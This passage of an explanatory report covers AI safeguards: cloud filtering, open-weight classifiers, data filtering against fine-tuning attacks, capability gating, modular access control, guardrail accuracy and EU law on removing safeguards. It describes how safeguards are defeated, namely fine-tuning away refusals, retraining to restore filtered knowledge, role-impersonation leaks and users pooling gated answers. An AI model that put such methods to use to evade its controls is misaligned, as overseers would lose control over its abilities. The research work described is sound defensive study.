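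Cloud hosts have more control because they see each request. A company that serves an open-weight model to paying customers can filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts, much as Anthropic does. Two hosts may serve the same weights with different safeguards, so a customer can't judge the protection by the model's name. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and warns that tests through Z.ai or another host may give different results, especially for safeguards.

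People depend more on hosts when a model is larger. According to Maier, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors, which hold 141 gigabytes apiece. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need only three. Few individuals could run Kimi K3 at home, but anyone with enough money can rent the processors and install the model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The rental company would not normally see the prompts.

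| Who | What they can enforce | Against whom | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Limits on what the model knows or can do; a delay or no release | Everyone who downloads the model | Train the ability back in, or use another model |
| Developer, through a licence | Terms of use, with a court's help | Users it can identify | Stay anonymous, or operate where courts won't help |
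| Download site | Registration, removal of files | People who use the site | Get a copy elsewhere |
| Cloud host | Filters, logs, suspension | Its own customers | Change hosts or run the model themselves |
| Deployer | Filters, logs, limits on staff access | Its own staff and users | Use the model outside the deployer's application |

### A classifier with the deployer's own rules

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can install open-weight safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two classifiers for this purpose, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Most classifiers learn their rules in training. Anthropic, for example, had to retrain its biology classifier to change what it blocked. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy written by the deployer as input each time it runs.

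Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software package that takes a policy from the deployer as ordinary text and gives it to the classifier as a system prompt. The classifier reasons about the message it is checking and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The deployer's software can then block the message or let it through.

The hospital whose violence filter blocked trauma notes would not need a cloud company's approval to write a policy that allows clinical descriptions of an assault but forbids threats. Even the larger classifier fits on one processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so the hospital would not need many machines. OpenAI does not offer these classifiers through its own services, so the policy and the patients' notes can stay on the hospital's infrastructure.

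This also leaves the hospital responsible for keeping the safeguard on. A programmer could delete a line of the policy or stop sending messages to the classifier, and no outside company would know. The hospital would need the same approval rules and change records as for a cloud filter.

The flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large sets of examples still do better on complex tasks. A deployer could use such a classifier for its most serious risks and gpt-oss-safeguard for rules that change often. Neither would hinder an attacker running a private copy of the main model, because the attacker has no reason to install a classifier.

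### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Only a safeguard built into the weights goes wherever the model goes. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tried to build one by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If a model never learned a subject, an attacker would have to teach it that subject from scratch.

They designed a filter with two stages. A program searches each document for terms linked to biological threats and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. Documents with two or more go to a small language model, which discards those it classifies as too close to the subject. The filter needs less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. The researchers filtered most of their data more crudely, discarding every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the total.

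The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

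To test whether the gap in knowledge would last, the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much training as earlier defences could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled a rival method called circuit breaking. A safeguard that survives ordinary training also helps honest companies, which might otherwise remove it by accident when they adapt a model to their work.

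Filtering has serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. Teaching a model false facts about biological threats did not clearly improve on filtering and often made the model better at the test questions.

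The test models were small. GLM-5.3 has about 46 times as many parameters, so the results may not apply to a model that can infer missing facts. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a government could use far more computing power. Filtering will probably work better for biology than for hacking, because much of the text that teaches a model to break software also teaches it to write and repair software.

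Methods applied after training have a worse record. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests run on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack, was a response to inflated claims. Developers often reported that their defences could resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred. A paper from May reached the conclusion in its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). A month later, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposed exposing models to more simulated attacks during training. Given this record, a developer should wait for outsiders to attack the new defence before relying on it.

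Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and its reduction of the new model's hacking skills may have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and others that such training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, and that more training can quickly revive hidden ones. An attacker could also go back to the original Kimi K3.

### How far behind are open models?

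A weak safeguard matters more on a more capable model, so the risk also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI, CAISI and the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, have estimated this lag in months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result.

| Estimate by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
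|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to be catching up in hacking. Some of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better predict how it will do on unfamiliar work.

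GLM-5.3 came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On harder tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

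But models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Kimi K3 struggled even on an easier simulated network. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 browser flaws, the most serious outcome was running any code the model chose. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so for about half of the flaws.

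### What people gain from open weights

Hugging Face kept its attack data private by running a model in-house. A hospital or law firm could protect its files the same way, without the storage arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic had to design. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter that summarised the 2026 International AI Safety Report, adds that people can adapt open weights to minority languages, which matters because training a leading model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

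Independent researchers can also study open models without the developer's permission. AISI relies on developers' goodwill to test closed models, but CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

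Vonk argues that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on his own machine. That would appeal to companies that lost Fable 5 without warning on 12 June. A week later, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the government might restrict open models next. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. This answers the worry about a chief executive who orders a private version without safeguards, because rivals and citizens would at least have capable models of their own. They would still be at a disadvantage if the executive's model was many months ahead.

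### Do open models make the restrictions on closed ones pointless?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions on closed models mostly hurt defenders. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on services where dedicated teams monitor and block them, because they can modify an open-weight model that is only a few months behind. He would therefore make the strongest hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

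Saxe's argument resembles Bianco's complaint about the "safety penalty", and both are strongest for tasks that open models can already do. Even then, blocking those tasks on a closed model may stop criminals who lack the skill or money to run a large model themselves.

The argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models seem to have, such as breaking into a network like Zero Energy. A developer that restricts such a model gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers can. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That head start had largely run out by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and it helped only where someone had fixed the flaws.

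A restriction on hacking help should therefore have a review date. When a new open-weight model comes out, the developer of a closed model could test whether the open model can do the tasks that the closed model's classifiers block, and loosen the classifiers where it can. This would keep the strictest limits on abilities where the closed model is still ahead.

The damage from open models has been hard to measure. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers who run their own copy leave no record with a provider, so investigators could easily miss the model's part in an attack. Lambert, a long-standing defender of open models, had doubts by the end of the month. *Was I wrong about open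 models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described October's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The disclosures alone do not show how much open models contributed, since defenders also use AI to find flaws.

The case for restricting closed models is stronger in biology. The estimates of the hacking gap do not cover biology, and an open model that is good at hacking may not be good at planning laboratory work. Defenders also gain less from wide access to the ability. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to customers within days, but a vaccine against a new virus would take much longer to develop, make and distribute.

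## Can permissions be built into the model itself?

Classifiers keep most users away from a closed model's dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Several research groups are trying to build the restriction into the model itself, so that what one set of weights can do depends on who is asking. A vetted vaccine researcher and a member of the public could then use the same model, but only the researcher could draw on its knowledge of virology.

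A developer could get much the same result by training a separate model for each kind of user and filtering the training data to suit. This is too expensive for the largest models. Four sensitive subjects, each either included in the data or filtered out, give 16 combinations, and each would need its own training run.

### A privilege level for each request

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply the principle of least privilege to the calculations inside a model. Their design handles each request in three steps:

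1. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as the user's role, the risk involved and how uncertain the model is.
2. A rule called the allocator turns those signals into a privilege level.
3. An enforcer applies that level while the model computes its answer, by limiting the calculations it can perform.

The enforcer works on the matrices, or large tables of numbers, that a model uses to transform its input. The researchers replace a matrix with the product of two others, B and A. This product is a sum of simple pieces, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃ and so on. Each piece combines one column of B with one row of A. The privilege level is the number of pieces the model may use. At level 2 it uses the first two, and at level 100 it uses the first 100. A model at a higher level can therefore do everything it could at a lower one, and the operator can change the level without changing the stored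 weights.

Removing parts of an ordinary model would ruin it. The researchers avoid this with extra training. Each step improves the model both at full privilege and at one randomly chosen lower level.

The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, using simple puzzles such as checking whether brackets match. Accuracy fell as they lowered the privilege level, and fell most on the hardest puzzles. They then compared five allocators at target accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%. An allocator that started at a low level and raised it when the model was uncertain used less privilege on average than one that always granted the maximum, but had to run the model more often.

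That allocator is designed to limit privilege on easy work, not to keep dangerous knowledge from unauthorized users. A hard question about a pathogen could make the model uncertain, and the allocator would then grant it more privilege. For safety, the allocator would need to base privilege on who the user is or how risky the subject is, and the puzzle experiments did not test such a rule.

In a second experiment, closer to the safety problem, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on about 1 billion tokens of general text, then gave different parts of it their own privilege levels. They found settings that lowered the model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving those in other subjects. They warn that clever prompts or further training may recover a suppressed ability and that these controls are "not standalone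 guarantees for safety".

### Combining restrictions and pooling answers

A real service would have many users under different restrictions. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) studied what happens when those restrictions combine. They fitted Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with 84 separate privilege dials, each with ten levels. The operator assigns each user a profile, which sets all 84 dials.

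A simplified example shows how profiles combine. Suppose a model has two dials, one for cyber work and one for biology, and a setting of 10 means full privilege. Ana may not use the model for cyber work, and Ben may not use it for biology.

| | Cyber dial | Biology dial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 3 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 |
| One user under both restrictions | 3 | 4 |
| Ana and Ben sharing answers | 10 | 10 |

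A user under both restrictions gets the lower setting on each dial, called the *meet* of the two profiles. Two users who share answers can reach the higher setting on each dial, called the *join*. If Ana asks the biology questions and Ben asks the cyber questions, together they can get everything the unrestricted model offers, even though both restrictions work perfectly. On Qwen3-1.7B, three of the four joins the researchers built were identical to the unrestricted model.

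Restrictions should combine well if turning down a dial never makes the model better at a forbidden subject. In that case, the meet could not be better at that subject than either profile, because it sets every dial at least as low as either one does. In practice, turning down a single dial raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements. But when the researchers combined whole profiles, no restriction weakened by more than 2.4 percentage points on questions held back for the final test, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

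Usefulness does not combine in the same way, because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 10, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 4, so the model still answers correctly. Both together reduce the margin to −2, so the model answers incorrectly. Two restrictions that each do no visible harm can therefore badly damage the model's performance in a subject that neither was meant to affect. The researchers saw this in SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size. No single profile changed its score on a group of unrelated subjects, including philosophy and US history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

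The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B on the held-back questions. The first three columns of figures show how many percentage points accuracy fell on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity.

| Profile meant to restrict | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
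| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Cyber | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 12% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 37% |

These restrictions are weak and poorly targeted. The biology profile lowered the model's score more in chemistry than in biology, where it removed less than a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing. The cyber profile slightly improved the model's cyber score, and the researchers found no cyber profile that kept the rise in perplexity within their 10% limit. Their account of how permissions combine would also apply to better mechanisms, but this one is far from ready for use as a safeguard.

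### Training that keeps knowledge in one place

Part of the difficulty may be that ordinary training spreads knowledge through the network. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent this. Training software calculates a small correction, or gradient, for each weight. Gradient routing sends the corrections from a chosen kind of text to a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

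Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, described in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, directed biology knowledge into reserved parts of the network, then set those parts to zero. To restore the lost biology, an attacker had to train the model on 92 million tokens, the same number as with strict data filtering. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge once training is over, 13 million were enough. The stricter version needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

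That method produces a model with or without knowledge of one subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several subjects that an operator can switch on or off separately. The researchers, most of them at AE Studio, worked with Anthropic and called their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, its general weights and its virology module both help predict the text. Training always updates the virology module but updates the general weights on only some of the virology batches, about half in the main experiment. Freezing the general weights more often isolates the subject better but reduces the model's overall knowledge. After training, the operator keeps the module on for approved users and turns it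 off for others.

The researchers first trained a model with 26 million parameters on 2 million children's stories, with modules for four topics such as alien encounters. They scored it against an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.77 means the modular model predicts a given kind of story as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
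|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA adds each topic to a filtered model afterwards, through a small attachment called an adapter. MaxEnt is meant to make a finished model forget topics, but a little retraining brought them almost all the way back, so it had mainly hidden them. A model scores 0.77 on a topic that GRAM has removed, and a model that never saw the topic scores 0.78. Both scores are high because most of a story about aliens, for example, is ordinary English.

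The next experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and more realistic data: 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to matching separate filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. It did as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas LoRA got worse in every subject when the researchers combined its adapters. One GRAM model can therefore replace separate models for all 16 combinations of modules.

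GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were poor, which matters because no developer can label all its training data correctly. When the researchers removed half of the labels from the data for a 400-million-parameter model, it scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering on subjects it was meant to lack, where lower is better. Filtering lets unlabelled virology into the whole model, whereas in GRAM a module that has already specialised in virology seems to absorb much of it.

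Across seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models still knew more about that subject than smaller ones. A very large model without its virology module might know more virology than a small model with one.

The attacks by Roland and colleagues were also mild. They retrained the models on about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million to attack their own filtered open-weight models. The cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, and ordinary code stayed in the general part of the model, so the experiments barely test whether GRAM could remove the ability to write exploits. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and do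 not know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would preserve the separation.

### Private experts added to a finished model

In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) leave the existing model unchanged and control access only to the parts they add. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters. They trained only the new parts, using about 16 million tokens showing how to use software tools.

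The operator's identity system supplies a yes or no with each request. In the two altered layers, a yes lets the router use only the private experts, and a no lets it use only the original ones. Nothing in the prompt can change this decision, so a user cannot gain access by claiming to be an administrator. If the record is missing or malformed, the system treats it as a no.

Huang and Singh tried 64 attack scenarios, including false claims of authority and batches that mixed approved and unapproved users. In all 96 cases where the system should have refused access, no private expert ran. Records from separate monitoring code attached to the experts matched the system's own logs. For comparison, they put a LoRA adapter of similar size behind a switch, and parts of it still ran 1,225 times when the switch was off. That was only 0.04% of its normal activity, but it shows that a setting marked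 "off" may not stop everything from running.

The private experts improved some skills but not others. On 75 tasks from ToolFailBench, a tool-use test, the success rate rose from 50.7% with the original experts to 72.0% with the private ones. On a harder test of 160 tasks, it barely changed, going from 15.0% to 14.4%. In a smaller repeat on another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the score on 100 tasks rose from 9% to 36%, and again no private expert ran without permission.

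Huang and Singh warn that blocking a module does not prove that the ability is absent, because the rest of the model may have learned it too. In their own results, for example, the model still completed half of the ToolFailBench tasks without the private experts. Their method suits a developer that wants to sell a newly trained skill to approved customers, but it would not restrict access to dangerous knowledge already in the model.

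### Permissions for company documents

Businesses can face a related problem when they fine-tune a model on data from several departments. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Permissioned LLMs* that a company's usual access rules can then fail, since an employee may get answers drawn from files they are not allowed to open.

Some researchers build permissions into a model by adjusting its internal activity according to the user's role. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using about 16,000 hospital documents and four staff roles, each with four levels of access. Between 0% and 2.5% of answers leaked restricted information, and the answers scored over 18% higher on a standard accuracy measure than those from the best earlier method.

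Leaks become more common when users try to cause them. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control*, tested a similar method on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 11,000 workplace questions. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the company only wrote its rules in the prompt. This is a large improvement, but a method that fails for one attempt in ten is not enough to protect payroll records, let alone weapons knowledge. Keeping a forbidden document out of the prompt is safer.

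### Can a guardrail tell who has permission?

All of these designs need something else to decide what a user may do. An AI agent's permission may depend on an email or a manager's note, so some companies use a second model, called a guardrail, to review each action. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails follow a stated authorisation.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios. Each paired one action with four sets of evidence, two that permitted the action and two that did not. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. A guardrail that always approves or always refuses would therefore get half the cases wrong. Three security experts labelled the cases, and the researchers used 160 of them to compare eight guardrail set-ups.

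Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 cases correctly. Qwen3Guard approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It looks for fixed categories of harmful content, and an unauthorised refund, for example, contains nothing offensive.

The researchers also used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control programs, which supplied the correct answers.

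| Guardrail | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests refused (of 767) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84.2% | Not broken out here | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | Not broken out here |

As a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-oss-safeguard caught the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 permitted requests. The access-control programs had answered every request correctly without a language model. A company that can write its permissions as formal rules should therefore enforce them with ordinary software, and use guardrail models only for permissions that exist only in everyday language.

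A count of blocked actions can also mislead. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out its reasoning in a structured form, it failed to give a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked all of those actions, so counting only prevented harm would have made a broken guardrail look strict. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved this, but the model still made some wrong decisions.

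### What could an auditor check?

An auditor can use a classifier's log to see whether a request passed the check, but not to establish that the model lacked the ability to fulfill it, because that ability stays in the weights either way.

With private experts, an auditor could confirm which parts of the model ran for a particular request and that the original weights had not changed. With GRAM, an auditor could retrain the version without virology on that subject and check whether it recovers any faster than a model that never learned it. The developer could also delete the virology module from the copies that serve the public, which, unlike a classifier, would keep that knowledge from anyone who stole one of those copies.

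Capability gating would be harder to check from outside. Vanagas and colleagues hoped that an auditor who could only send requests could tell whether a profile had removed knowledge or merely hidden it. They predicted that hidden knowledge would reappear when profiles were combined. This pattern was strong on the questions used to choose the profiles (correlation 0.88) but disappeared on the held-back questions (−0.39). The auditor would therefore need access to the model's internal activity.

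Even a perfect record of the model's calculations would not show that the right person was using the account, or that an approved user kept the answers private. Huang and Singh also assume that nobody has tampered with the identity system, the routing software or the logs. An auditor who doubts the operator would have to inspect those too.

Classifiers are easier to correct than GRAM modules. Anthropic redrew the boundary of its biology classifier within weeks, without touching Fable 5's weights. A GRAM virology module contains whatever the developer labelled as virology before training began, so moving that boundary could mean retraining the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also acknowledges that some abilities may be impossible to separate.

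Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is "not sure it ever will be". The other studies describe experiments on open-weight models and report no commercial use. Anthropic still relies on outside safeguards to separate Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2.

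## What does the law require of those who remove a safeguard?

Neither European nor American law contains a general ban on removing a safeguard from an AI model. The European Union's AI Act and two state laws, in California and New York, place duties on companies in particular roles, mainly those that train large models or sell systems for sensitive uses. These duties apply to someone who removes a safeguard only if they already have one of those roles or the change gives them one. Claims for compensation follow separate rules.

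### The European timetable

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which are used for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, or as a safety component of a regulated product. General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have their own rules.

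The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several dates in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, set out the new timetable.

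| Rules | Apply from | Effect of the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes | 2 December 2027 | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

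The postponed rules include those on modifying high-risk systems and keeping their logs, so neither set binds anyone yet.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer or other outsider takes on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, make a "substantial modification" to one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

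A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it when first assessing the system, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants and filters out references to pregnancy, and an administrator turns the filter off. If the provider's assessment relied on that filter, the employer could become the provider of the altered tool and take on the testing and paperwork that role requires. If the provider had assessed the tool with the filter both on and off, and offered the setting to customers, the employer would probably remain a deployer.

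Under this definition, it doesn't matter how much effort or money a change takes. One click could count as a substantial modification, and an expensive upgrade might not if the provider had planned it.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it still has to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception suits cases where a customer turns a developer's general chatbot into a hiring tool, but it fits the pregnancy filter case poorly because that hiring tool was high-risk from the start.

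Removing a safeguard could also end an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A provider that removes an important filter after the rules apply might therefore have to bring the whole system into compliance.

Companies still have little guidance on substantial modification or on how responsibility passes between them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a think-tank paper, reports that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on both.

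### A third of the original training

For general-purpose models, the rule depends on the size of the change. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the basic test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission generally presumes that it does if the modifier uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

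Removing a safeguard takes far less compute than the threshold of a third of the original training compute. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks would be 0.002% of that model's original training. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs $1,200, which would be a third of the training cost only if the model had cost $3,600 to train. Switching off a separate classifier uses no training compute.

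A compute threshold is a poor way to detect the removal of a refusal, because the dangerous ability is already in the weights and the modifier only has to expose it. Such a threshold works reasonably well for detecting new abilities, which usually take a lot of training to add.

A regulator could argue that a change using little compute still makes the modifier a provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion", and the Commission assesses significant changes case by case. Removing the refusals from a model that excels at hacking could well increase its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. A modifier who had relied on that answer would have a strong defence.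 Even a modifier above the threshold has duties only for the modification.

### What the largest developers have promised

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

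Signatories to the Code commit to writing a safety framework, assessing a model's risks before release, deciding whether those risks are acceptable, and putting suitable safeguards in place. The Code's examples of safeguards include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and access limited to vetted users. Signatories explain their reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office and update the report if a later change seriously undermines the case for releasing the model.

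A developer that lifts a classifier for some customers should therefore be able to show the AI Office why the risk is still acceptable, perhaps because it has vetted those customers and monitors them. The Code doesn't require any particular classifier to stay on. The European Union stated in the July amendments that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

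The Act exempts providers from most of its technical documentation requirements if they publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, together with information about its design and use. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a leading open-weight developer still has to assess and reduce that risk before publishing the weights. The rules for high-risk systems also exempt makers of free, open-source tools from needing a written agreement with a provider who builds their tools into such a system, but this exemption does not cover developers of general-purpose models.

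### A ban that depends on missing safeguards

The ban that took effect on 2 December is the closest European law comes to making a safeguard compulsory. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it.

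The amendments list refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A provider can choose among them, but it has to prevent the output reliably and correct misuse that people report. If a provider switched off the only effective filter on an image generator for all its customers, it could be selling a banned product the same day, even though the model's weights had not changed.

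For open-weight models, the provider's responsibility depends largely on how hard the safeguard is to remove. The provider is responsible for output that people can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code to disable an image filter would hardly count as significant. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it takes some skill but can be cheap.

Deployers break this law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A company that uses a poorly protected image generator to make furniture advertisements does not break it. Whether testers have a defence if they try to produce abuse material to check a safeguard depends on national law.

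### Which logs Europe will require

The AI Act will require every high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify a danger or a substantial modification. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The July amendments changed when these duties start but not the articles that contain them.

A hospital that controls its own logs must therefore keep them even if its model developer stores nothing. The rules do not specifically require a record of who approved a change or why. They also do not cover most ordinary uses of a general-purpose model, so a company that uses one to write code or marketing copy has no logging duty under these articles.

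The AI Office can also order companies that make both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, to retain any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting evidence, but it couldn't recover prompts the company had already deleted under zero data retention.

### Frameworks and incident reports in California

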